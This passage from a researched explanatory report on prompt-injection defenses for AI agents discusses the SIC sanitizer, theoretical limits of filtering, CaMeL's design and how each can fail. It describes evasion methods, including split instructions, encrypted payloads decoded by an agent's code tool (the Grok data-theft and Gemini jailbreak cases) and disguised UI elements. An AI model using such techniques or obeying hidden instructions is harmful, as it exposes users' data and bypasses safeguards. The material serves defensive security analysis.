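The paper describes the repetition in two ways. According to the abstract, SIC inspects the text, rewrites it and inspects the result, repeating this until the text is clean or SIC reaches a limit. The algorithm in the main text instead rewrites the text a fixed number of times, whatever it contains, and runs its tests only at the end. The January 2026 revision still contains both descriptions.

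If a detector decides whether to rewrite a text, an attacker who fools the detector avoids the rewriting. Walter and colleagues point out this weakness in defenses such as PromptArmor. With unconditional passes, the model rewrites every text at least once, even one that the detector would have accepted. But it also rewrites harmless text. In the researchers' example, "Please pay the amount..." becomes "Payment can be made...", after which some agents fail to do what the user asked.

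The loop described in the abstract stops when a detector accepts the text, and the algorithm stops after a set number of passes. Neither checks whether another pass would change the text, so the result may not be a fixed point.

### Results with one to three passes

Walter and colleagues tested SIC on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks, with agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B or Kimi K2. They used three static attacks, whose wording doesn't adapt to the defense. SIC was the only defense in their comparison with an attack success rate of 0%. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, had the highest utility without an attack (79.4%), but one of the attacks succeeded against it 26% of the time.

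SIC achieved this with a single pass that masked instructions, and without testing chunks. The perfect score is therefore not evidence for repetition.

The researchers varied the design in further tests with GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B. Masking, rephrasing and deleting all reduced attack success to zero, but masking preserved the most utility under attack. Rephrasing preserved the least, because some rephrased sentences still set off the detector and others obscured the user's task. Masking also has the advantage that its placeholder keeps the text on either side apart, as markers do in web filters.

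Going from one pass to three generally lowered utility on clean text, especially for GPT-4.1 mini. It slightly raised Qwen3-32B's utility under attack, which Walter and colleagues count as a small gain in robustness. Attack success was already zero after one pass, so this test couldn't show whether more passes stop more attacks. The researchers made one pass the default.

Splitting the text into more chunks also lowered utility, because the detector raised more false alarms. But it made the detector much harder to evade. When a language model reworded instructions until the detector did not flag them, 99% got past a detector that examined only the whole text. With two or three chunks, 35% did, and combining both methods lowered this to 25%. Many of these texts no longer worked as instructions after the rewriter processed them. Across all the banking tasks, 4 of 144 attacks (2.8%) succeeded.

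### An attack that adapts to the defense

The researchers then used the search method of Nasr and colleagues, in which a language model keeps modifying the most successful texts. It assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and prepares a separate text for each task, which Walter and colleagues consider unrealistic but useful as a worst case. They ran it on part of AgentDojo with GPT-5 mini:

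| Defense | Attack success | Median queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 75% | 45 |
| MELON | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 49% | 82 |
| SIC | 15% | 126 |

SIC did much better than the next-best defense, and the attacks that succeeded took about twice as many queries as those against an undefended agent. Walter and colleagues don't state how many passes SIC made in this test, so it's unclear whether repetition contributed.

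The successful attacks used text that isn't phrased as a command. SIC's rewriter and detector both look for commands, so they can leave such text unchanged, and another pass would repeat the same check on the same text.

The researchers add that these texts look harmless in isolation and take effect only together with the rest of the agent's task. They conclude that future detectors need to consider more of the context. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a sanitizer that does this. It runs when untrusted text appears to be driving an action the agent has proposed, and it receives the user's request and a description of the tool the agent would use. CausalArmor also masks the agent's earlier reasoning, because an agent that has already adopted an injected instruction may keep following it after the sanitizer has removed it from the untrusted text.

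### Does the fixed-point guarantee carry over?

The proof for deleting listed words shows that the loop ends and that the final text contains none of those words. A developer can also make a rewriting loop end, but no number of passes can prove that the final text is free of injected instructions, because prose doesn't meet the conditions of the proof.

**An exact test.** A program can determine with certainty whether a text contains "cat". Whether a text contains an injected instruction is a matter of judgment, and a detector can get it wrong. Let I(y) mean that the text y contains an instruction the agent would wrongly follow, and D(y) that the detector finds one. A loop that ends when D(y) is false has removed every instruction only if

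I(y) implies D(y), for every text y.

The detector must never miss. For "cat" this holds automatically, because I and D are the same comparison of letters. Nobody has shown that it holds for a detector of injected instructions, and the attacks on SIC show that its detector misses some.

There is also evidence that training on known attacks teaches models the wrong distinction. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li et al., 2026) found that models trained to resist prompt injection often reacted to text that looked like an attack rather than to its intent, and that accuracy fell by up to 40% on topics outside the training data. SIC uses prompts instead of this kind of training, but it failed in a similar way, since the text that got through lacked the usual form of an instruction.

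Unlike deletion, rewriting doesn't have to shorten the text, so repeated rewriting may never reach a fixed point. For example, a model could rewrite text A as B and then rewrite B as A.

Language models can fall into a cycle when they paraphrase a text repeatedly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase each result, for 15 rounds. The texts settled into two alternating groups, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. On a scale where 1 means a paraphrase is identical to the one two rounds back, GPT-4o averaged 0.81 and Llama 3 70B averaged 0.60. Changing the prompt or the model from round to round didn't break the pattern. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reviews similar findings for program code, which can alternate between a few versions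 when a model revises it repeatedly.

These results show that repeated rewriting doesn't always reach a fixed point, but they don't show that SIC would alternate. A paraphrasing model has to change the text every time, while a sanitizer is supposed to leave clean text alone. Wang and colleagues also attribute the cycles to tasks that a model can reverse, such as paraphrasing or translating, but once a sanitizer has replaced an instruction with a placeholder, the next pass can't restore it.

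A developer can easily fix this problem by limiting the number of passes, as SIC does, or by allowing only deletions. CommandSans can only delete tokens, so if it ran repeatedly, it would make at most one change per token before stopping. But it might stop with an instruction still in the text.

StruQ's filter deletes six known strings, so its developers could state exactly what its output would not contain. There is no complete list of injected instructions. *SPILLWAY* (2026) comes closest, with a sanitizer that follows fixed rules and never calls a language model. It replaces forged chat turns, text that tells the agent what to do or answer, and claims that a payee's account number has changed. It also checks for a benchmark's attack template.

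With rules like these, a developer can work out exactly which texts the sanitizer will change. Applying the rules in a loop could guarantee that no rule matches the final text, but that text could still contain an instruction in a form that the rules don't describe. A rule written for a benchmark's own template also improves the score on that benchmark but may not help elsewhere.

A program that deletes "cat" always produces the same output from the same input, but a language model may not, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Walter and colleagues reduced this randomness as far as they could and still saw slight differences between runs.

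A random rewriter may return a text unchanged on one run and alter it on the next, so whether the text is a fixed point is a matter of probability. An attacker can also exploit this randomness by submitting the same text repeatedly. If a sanitizer lets a certain text through 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

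A stable output shows only that the rewriter found nothing to change, or that the detector accepted the text. If a rewriter recognized instructions only in English, an instruction in French would be a fixed point from the start, and more passes would not remove it.

### Glukhov and colleagues on judging text by its meaning

A perfect detector would remove this problem, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that there are limits to how well any filter can judge text by its meaning. They developed the argument in a revised version, *Position* (2024). Ilia Shumailov later co-wrote the paper on SIC.

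They focused mainly on users who try to get forbidden answers out of a model, whereas SIC protects an honest user from a stranger's text. But both kinds of filter have to determine what a text means.

Glukhov and colleagues start from an ideal filter f and a set P of permitted texts. If x is in P, then f(x) = x. Otherwise, f returns some text in P, such as "I am unable to answer". This filter is idempotent because its output is always in P. The difficulty is deciding whether a text belongs to P.

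#### Programs whose behavior nobody can predict

A filter may have to decide whether a program contained or described in a text is harmful. By Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can always tell a harmful program from a harmless one.

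The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also shows only that hard cases exist, not that an attacker can find them. The researchers say that demanding a correct verdict on every program may be "overly conservative". The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious filter that avoids the problem by rejecting every program it can't verify, though such a filter would reject many harmless programs.

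#### Answers in disguise

Another of their arguments also holds for texts of limited length. An encoded version of a forbidden answer should be forbidden too if the user can decode it. Suppose the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, including one that swaps a permitted text p with a forbidden text q and leaves all other texts unchanged. When the model outputs p, it may be delivering q in encoded form. A filter that checks only the output can't distinguish these cases, so it would have to forbid p. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must forbid everything or nothing.

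This argument depends on strong assumptions. Existing models can't carry out every transformation reliably, although Glukhov and colleagues expect the risk to grow as models improve and gain tools for running code. The swap in the proof is also of little use to an attacker, because a user who knows that p stands for q already has q. The researchers accept that a real attack needs a general encoding method that works on answers the user hasn't seen. They also state that the result covers only filters that check the output without access to the user's request.

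#### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Their remaining argument is closest to recombination. A forbidden text w can often be put together from permitted parts:

w = S(e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ)

Here S is the structure that shows the user how to combine the parts. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that are each useful in ordinary software. A user can ask for each function in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards, so the filter checks only one harmless request at a time.

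Even the ideal filter fails here, because each part is in P. Every part is a fixed point, so repeating the filter changes nothing. In the extreme case, the filter permits only two answers. Glukhov and colleagues show that a user could treat them as 0 and 1 and extract a forbidden text bit by bit, provided the model follows the necessary instructions and no filter blocks the requests.

The user must know the structure S, which limits the danger. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has not revealed a secret, because the user would need to know the secret to put the letters in order. How much a real attacker gains therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the parts rather than the assembly. The researchers say this has to be judged case by case.

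With prompt injection, the agent assembles the pieces. A sanitizer that cleans two emails separately might leave a harmless-looking sentence in each, and the agent might read them together as one request. As with "ca" and "t", joining the texts before filtering them is better. For prose, this makes it possible for the detector to catch the combined meaning, but doesn't guarantee it.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up to this work, concludes that developers should measure how much a model's answers help someone infer forbidden information, not just whether each answer is harmful by itself. It warns that proper defenses will make models less useful to honest users.

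*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a partial solution, a classifier that judges each part of a model's answer together with the conversation so far. Its developers found that attacks split into fragments often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the model had to put the fragments back together. This helps only when all the fragments are in one conversation, not when a user spreads them over several accounts or different companies' models.

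### Filters that are weaker than the model

Glukhov and colleagues did not prove that filtering a model's input is impossible in the same strict sense. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that, for some models, an input filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly speaking, recognizing the harmful prompts takes more computation than the filter has.

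A related theorem is more relevant to sanitizers because it covers filters that can modify a prompt instead of just rejecting it. It applies only to a limited class of modifications.

The proofs rely on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography. They show only that some models are vulnerable, and the researchers concede that the model they construct may seem contrived. To show that filters also fail in practice, they ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small filters. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. These results don't confirm the theorem, because they reflect ordinary mistakes and a stronger filter might have caught the same prompts.

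The result for fast filters doesn't cover a sanitizer that uses as much computation as the agent's own model. SIC can use a large model as its rewriter, and its known failures don't depend on hidden computation, so a better detector might catch them. But developers often choose small filters to save time and money, and Ball and colleagues show that this choice can leave a weakness that no filter design removes.

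### When another pass catches a mistake

Repetition can be useful even without a guarantee. Walter and colleagues argue that a later pass can catch what an earlier one missed. How often this happens depends on why the first pass failed.

Suppose a model misses an instruction 10% of the time by chance, and that each pass is independent. Three passes then all miss it 0.1% of the time. But suppose there are also instructions that the model never recognizes, and that they make up 5% of all attacks. After n passes, the share of attacks that remain is

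0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ

This gives 14.5% after one pass, 6.0% after two and 5.1% after three. Further passes bring the share closer to 5% but never below it. An attacker who can experiment will look for texts in that 5%, so repetition may lose most of its benefit when attacks are adaptive rather than fixed.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same combination of random and lasting errors when models estimated unknown quantities. When one model answered a question repeatedly, its answers varied almost independently around an average. But that average was often wrong, and different models tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Asking repeatedly removed the random variation but not the shared error. The reasoning also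 applies to sanitizers, but the figures don't, because the study used small models and numerical questions.

Using a different model for the second pass might help more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model misses 10% of injected instructions and the other misses 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% get past both. If the weaker model misses everything the better one misses, 5% get past both, and the weaker model adds nothing.

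Real models fall in between. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' answers. At that correlation, the two models in the example would both miss about 2.1%. This is less than half the better model's rate, but four times the rate for independent errors.

Choosing models from different developers made little difference to how many errors they shared. Depending on how the researchers read the models' internal states, pairs from different families shared slightly fewer errors than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%) or slightly more (8.9% against 8.4%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33%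 expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

Neither study tested injected instructions, where an attacker can also search for text that gets past both models at once. A developer who wants to rely on a second model would need to measure how often it catches injected instructions that the first one misses, using attacks designed against the pair.

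### Halting when the text is still doubtful

SIC's other advantage is that, like Django's strip_tags, it can stop instead of passing on doubtful text. Similarly, GitHub Next's *Canary*, a gate that screens text before an agent processes it further, takes a vote among several detectors and blocks the text if the result is uncertain.

Halting limits the damage from text that the rewriter can't clean but the detector flags. It doesn't stop text that gets past both, and the adaptive attacks on SIC succeeded by using such text.

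Halting an agent when a detector flags a text also interrupts legitimate work. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and the agent reads 20 texts to complete a task. If the errors are independent, the agent will halt in 18% of tasks without any attack. If the detector also tests three chunks of each text at the same error rate, this rises to 55%. Real errors on a text and its chunks would overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but these extra false alarms are why testing chunks reduced SIC's utility.

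An attacker can also exploit halting by sending text that sets off the detector to stop the agent. Walter and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis. When an agent can transfer money, a blocked task is usually better than a payment to a thief. But if the agent sorts a public complaints inbox, anyone could stop it with a single email, so the developer might prefer to set the doubtful message aside for a person and let the agent continue with the rest.

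## Hidden instructions that the model itself decodes

Sanitizers for prose can remove only the instructions they recognize. An attacker can hide an instruction by splitting it up or encoding it, and rely on the language model to restore it. The sanitizer then finds only harmless fragments or meaningless characters.

### A check that comes too early

An agent's filter usually checks outside text as it arrives. The model then reads the same text and can pass parts of it to tools, including one that runs code. If the model or a tool decodes the text, the result enters the model's context, and the agent may act on it without another check. IIS had a similar decode-then-execute chain, in which it decoded a path again after checking it.

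Repeating the filter would not help, because encoded text that it doesn't recognize is already a fixed point.

IIS was easier to repair, though, because it decoded every such request the same way, so Microsoft could move the check to after the last decoding. A language model has no fixed decoding stage. It may correct a misspelling, translate a sentence, join two fragments or write a program to decode something, depending on the text and the task. A developer can't know in advance which of these will happen, or how often.

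### Split instructions in 2023

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of this problem in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. They observed that models had begun to behave like simple programs, which can store pieces of text, join them and carry out steps in order. A user could therefore send a forbidden request in pieces and have the model assemble it.

The researchers tested this on OpenAI's models with 25 scenarios, such as hate speech and phishing emails. OpenAI had separate filters for requests and answers, and had trained its models not to give useful answers to harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if it got past all three defenses. These defenses blocked the plain request in 12 of the 25 scenarios. Split requests succeeded in 11 of those 12 (92%), though the sample was small.

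The output filter ran after the model had put the request together, but it still missed most of these cases. So even a late check can fail if it doesn't detect the harmful text. After the researchers notified OpenAI, the company blocked many of their prompts, but modified versions still worked.

Kang and colleagues concluded that input filters are limited because nobody can always predict what a program will do without running it. Glukhov and colleagues later gave much the same reason. Kang's group also conjectured that attackers could use encoding or encryption, but left this for later research.

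The HackAPrompt competition of 2023 tested similar tricks on a much larger scale. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for three models. Competitors tried to make a model abandon its task and either print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Some of the ten challenges blocked a word from the phrase, so competitors had to get the model to write a word that their own text could not contain, the same problem that the MySpace worm had solved in a browser.

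Competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody solved the last, which accepted only emojis. The organizers identified 29 techniques, including splitting, but competitors often combined them, so the overall results don't measure how well splitting works by itself.

In both studies the attacker was the model's user. The 2025 survey *Agentic AI Security* describes how a stranger could do the same to an agent that screens job applications. Fragments in different parts of the documents look harmless, and the instruction appears "only upon recombination", when the agent summarizes them together.

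### What changed as models improved

Encoded instructions did not always work. In 2024, StruQ tested injections in base64, a common way to write data using letters, digits and a few symbols. None succeeded, even on 7-billion-parameter models without a defense.

That test measured only whether a model carried out the instruction, so the zero doesn't show whether the models couldn't decode it, decoded it and ignored it, or never tried to decode it.

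Since then, models have become better at reading encoded text, which they need for ordinary work such as handling data from other programs. Many products also let models run code. The later attacks used different models, products and instructions, so we can't conclude from them that either change made encoded attacks possible.

A model can often read a simple encoding directly, but it can't work out strongly encrypted text by predicting the next token, even if it has the key. It has to run a decryption program, so an attack that depends on strong encryption works only against an agent with a tool for running code.

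### The Adversa report on Grok and Gemini

On August 20, 2026, the security firm Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft*, which describes tests of such an attack on the public chatbots Grok, from xAI, and Gemini, from Google.

In the Grok test, a user asked for a summary of a web page that contained encrypted instructions. The page also contained everything needed to decrypt them, but the filter only classified text and didn't run code. Grok decrypted the instructions with its own code tool and followed them, sending the user's data to a server the attacker chose. The user took no other action and saw no warning or request for confirmation.

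The data consisted of the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and everything they had typed in that conversation. This is less than the "chat histories" in the report's title might suggest, but a single conversation can be very private, and the one in the demonstration included health information.

The attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts since June, according to Cyber Security News (2026), though this figure does not appear in Adversa's own report. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 60%. The failures reportedly came from decryption errors rather than from a filter. If so, a model that runs code more reliably could be easier to attack with this method. There were no reports of real attackers using it, according to the same article.

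The Gemini test was a jailbreak, so the user was the attacker. Gemini produced instructions for building an incendiary weapon, which its filters normally block. With a different hidden text, it revealed its system instructions. It also encrypted the forbidden answer, so an output filter couldn't read that either. Adversa's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, said in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that the data theft doesn't work on Gemini because its code tool can't reach outside websites.

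Adversa gives these dates for its contact with xAI:

- On June 3, it reported the attack directly and through xAI's bug bounty program. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix.
- On August 4 and 10, it tried again and received no reply.
- On August 19, the attack still worked on Grok.

The next day Adversa published its findings without the working texts. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, didn't respond to The Register, and SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) contains no statement from xAI.

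Adversa didn't notify Google, because Google's program for reporting vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks. The success rate against Gemini nevertheless fell sharply between June and August. Adversa couldn't tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

The firm believes the attack works partly because a model is more likely to follow instructions in the output of its own code than in text from a web page. This is plausible, but the report gives no success rate for the same instructions in plain text, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from this tendency and how much from the filter's inability to read the encoded text.

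### Checking again after decoding

The closest equivalent to Microsoft's repair of IIS is to check the text again whenever something has decoded or assembled it. Where a developer can put this second check depends on how the attacker hid the instruction:

| How the instruction is hidden | What restores it | Where a program can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Split into pieces | The model, as it reads them together | In the joined text, before the model reads it |
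| Simple encoding | The model or a tool | In a decoded copy, before the model reads it |
| Strong encryption | Code that the agent runs | In the output of that code |

Joining the text doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognize a split instruction. In tests by Kang and colleagues, OpenAI's filter for requests received all the pieces of each instruction in one message and still missed most of the instructions.

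For simple encodings, a filter can decode a copy, check it and pass on the original. This avoids the damage that repeated decoding did to the product name "100%beef". But the filter has to anticipate every encoding the model can read. In *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) argues that decoding before inspection is resource-intensive and error-prone, while flagging all heavily encoded text would cause many false alarms. The argument is reasonable, since harmless web pages and emails contain plenty of encoded data, but Wang doesn't measure either drawback.

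Strong encryption makes a hidden instruction harder for the first filter to detect, but the second check can still catch it. A program has to decrypt the text, so another program can examine the output before the model reads it. When a model reads a simple encoding directly, the decoded instruction may never appear outside the model.

Adversa tested a check of this kind by repeating the Grok attack on a coding agent protected by Adversa's own security product. The product stopped the attack as soon as the decrypted text appeared. This shows that a second check can work in the right place, but it is one result from a company that sells the product. Adversa doesn't report how often the product stops the attack, how many harmless tasks it interrupts or how much time it adds.

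A coding agent may run dozens of programs during one task, so false alarms would also add up, as they did when SIC tested several chunks of each text.

The decrypted text is an ordinary injected instruction, so the second check can miss it like any other. Utevsky told The Register that an attacker might also split an instruction into several encrypted pieces for the agent's code to join. Adversa hasn't demonstrated this, but a detector that examined each decrypted piece separately could miss the instruction.

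### Treating decoded text as untrusted

A system can also track where text came from, so that it doesn't have to recognize the instruction. Text from a web page would remain untrusted after the agent decrypted, translated or summarized it. Adversa recommends controls on any tool call whose inputs come from fetched or decrypted text. In the Grok case, such a control could have stopped the request that carried the user's data, because the request's destination came from the page.

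A strict version of this rule would make a browsing agent much less useful. The agent couldn't follow even an ordinary link, because the link's address also comes from the page. The problem grows during long tasks, since an agent that reads a web page early may use something from it in most of its later work. A looser rule could allow ordinary links but stop requests that contain private data. The software would then have to recognize that data even if the agent had encoded it.

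Adversa suggests reviewing encrypted text that comes with decryption instructions, rather than automatically blocking all of it. It also suggests raising an alarm when an agent reads untrusted text, runs code and then contacts an unfamiliar server. This approach should interrupt fewer harmless tasks than a ban on encrypted text, but Adversa publishes no comparison.

### Limiting what the agent may do next

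The remaining protection is to limit the damage after an instruction gets through. Adversa recommends asking the user before an agent contacts a new server, publishes something or changes files outside its workspace. The request should show the actual data the agent is about to send. In the Grok attack, the hidden instructions used a template that Grok filled in with the user's details, so a user who saw only the template might have approved it. Adversa says the software should refuse the action if nobody is available to answer.

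The difference between Grok and Gemini somewhat supports this approach. The data theft failed on Gemini, which Utevsky attributes to its code tool having no access to outside websites. But this restriction didn't stop Gemini from producing a forbidden answer, because that required no connection to another server. Limits on actions protect against harmful actions, but a system that must also withhold certain information needs another safeguard.

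These limits hinder some agents more than others. A chatbot that summarizes web pages rarely needs to send a user's details anywhere. A coding agent runs programs and downloads software all day, so frequent requests for permission would slow it down, and its user might start approving them without reading. Adversa considers coding agents the more dangerous targets, because they often hold passwords and other credentials that are worth more than a chat user's name and location.

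Kang and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that computer security often confines programs, for example by restricting which memory they can use. They hoped others would find equivalents for language models.

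## Designs that do not depend on cleaning the text

Limits on an agent's actions still work when every filter has failed. Databases have long had a stronger protection, the prepared statement, which keeps the command separate from the data. Some researchers are now trying to build a similar separation around language models.

### How prepared statements work

A prepared statement lets an application look up a customer's name in three steps:

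1. The application sends the query with a question mark in place of the name. In an example from GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022), the query asks for the account balance of the user whose name is "?".
2. The database compiles the query, which means that it works out what to do: find one name in a table and return the balance.
3. The application sends the name, and the database looks for it in the table.

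In a parameterized query, the database finishes parsing the SQL command before it uses the customer's name, so nothing in the name can change the command. A search for O'Brien works without escaping. If someone enters SQL instead of a name, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name and finds none. Recombination is also harmless, because pieces that join only form a different name.

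Parameterized queries can't use a question-mark placeholder for some parts, such as a table name, so the developer still has to check those. Parameters also protect only the query that uses them. If another program later reads a stored value and pastes it into its own query, the database can run that value as a command.

According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. But it ranked second on MITRE's 2025 list, so some software evidently still lacks the remedy.

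### Why a language model has no such boundary

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that a database handles instructions and data differently, but a language model doesn't. Engineers can enforce the distinction between instructions and data to defend against SQL injection, XSS and buffer overflows (in which overlong input overwrites a program's memory). Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory according to its purpose.

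Detectors, special training such as StruQ's, and marks around the data all try to add the distinction between instructions and data to a model that lacks it. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely.

He suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary one, but David C argues that they can't make a language model immune, so they should limit the damage:

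- Ordinary code should restrict what the system can do, whatever the model decides.
- A model that reads a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. An assistant that processes email from anyone would then have no access to sensitive tools.
- Developers should log the model's tool calls and investigate failed ones, because attackers usually need several attempts.
- Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but customers should be wary of any product that claims to stop them.

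If an organization can't accept the remaining risk, he adds, the task may not suit a language model.

Restrictions can also fail if they are too simple. In a talk reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel said that lists of permitted commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already permitted. A check therefore has to cover what an agent does with a tool as well as which tool it uses.

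### How CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. David C cites it as one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design. In CaMeL, the software around the model separates instructions from data, so the model doesn't have to distinguish them. Soft Instruction Control is a related but less strict design that cleans outside text and then lets the agent's main model read it.

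Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with a harmless task in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A "privileged" model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with commands to fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder to that address.
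2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the email and records that its contents are untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the recipient. The address came from the email, so it is untrusted too. If the user's rules list it as a known address, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

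Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. The privileged model never receives that instruction, and its program contains no command for forwarding mail. The instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address. The program uses the address as the compiled query uses the name that replaces the question mark. Splitting or encrypting the instruction doesn't help the attacker here, because no version of it reaches the model that chooses the actions.

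Willison had proposed a design with two models in 2023, but it did not record where each piece of data came from. An attacker could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the assistant would have written to it. CaMeL checks the recipient against a list of known addresses, which prevents this unless the wrong address is also on the list.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the central guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can take only the actions in a plan made from trusted information. Data may determine which planned branch the agent follows, but it can't add a new one.

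### CaMeL's results and their price

With this guarantee in force, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two injections that the benchmark counted as successful. One came from a document that the user had told the agent to follow, which is outside CaMeL's stated scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted this as following the injected instructions.

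Later tests found a much larger drop in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against undefended agents. But the share of tasks completed when not under attack fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens.

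Small models often failed to write a program that ran, one of them in 68% of runs. Such a failure leaves the user's task undone but rarely lets an attack succeed. Xu and colleagues contrast this with Progent, a defense in which the model writes a list of permitted actions. Mistakes in those lists let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five commercial models on tasks about managing industrial equipment. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the model had to plan before it read any data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the branches planned in advance, so it cannot add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

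A later paper by some of CaMeL's creators describes several other designs with a similar trade-off. As Willison (2025) notes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, these designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

AgentDojo measures this drawback better than it tests the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the benchmark to teams of agents and found that CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that this may only mean the attacks were weak.

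The case for CaMeL therefore rests mainly on its design and on whether the software follows it. The software sometimes doesn't, because the interpreter can fail to detect that a value depends on untrusted data if the data only determined which branch the program took.

### What CaMeL does not prevent

An attacker who can't add an action may still influence the data that a planned action uses. For example, a false statement in an email can end up in the agent's summary. Permission rules can stop some harmful uses of data, but someone has to write and maintain them.

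*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with one model when the rules were off. Turning the rules on blocked every attack, but the agent then completed far fewer tasks. Rules that require approval also depend on the user reading each request.

Separating instructions from data can't protect an agent when the user asks it to treat the data as instructions. For example, one AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In a test without permission rules, the model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file chose the actions.

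An attacker can also steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click on it. The planner has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover many situations. An average plan had about 40 branches, versus about four for an AgentDojo task. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

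The researchers then disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement, which led to the attacker's site. Permission rules are hard to write for these agents because the same click command could close a window or delete a file.

The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues had a coordinating agent get job applicants' details from a database agent, summarize them, and ask a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the details to an outside address.

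This mistake and its remedy are the same as when a program pastes a stored name into a new database query. The researchers built a version that sends the request and the data separately and shows the receiving agent's planner only the request. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against this version, but it lowered completion on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

### Checking where an action goes

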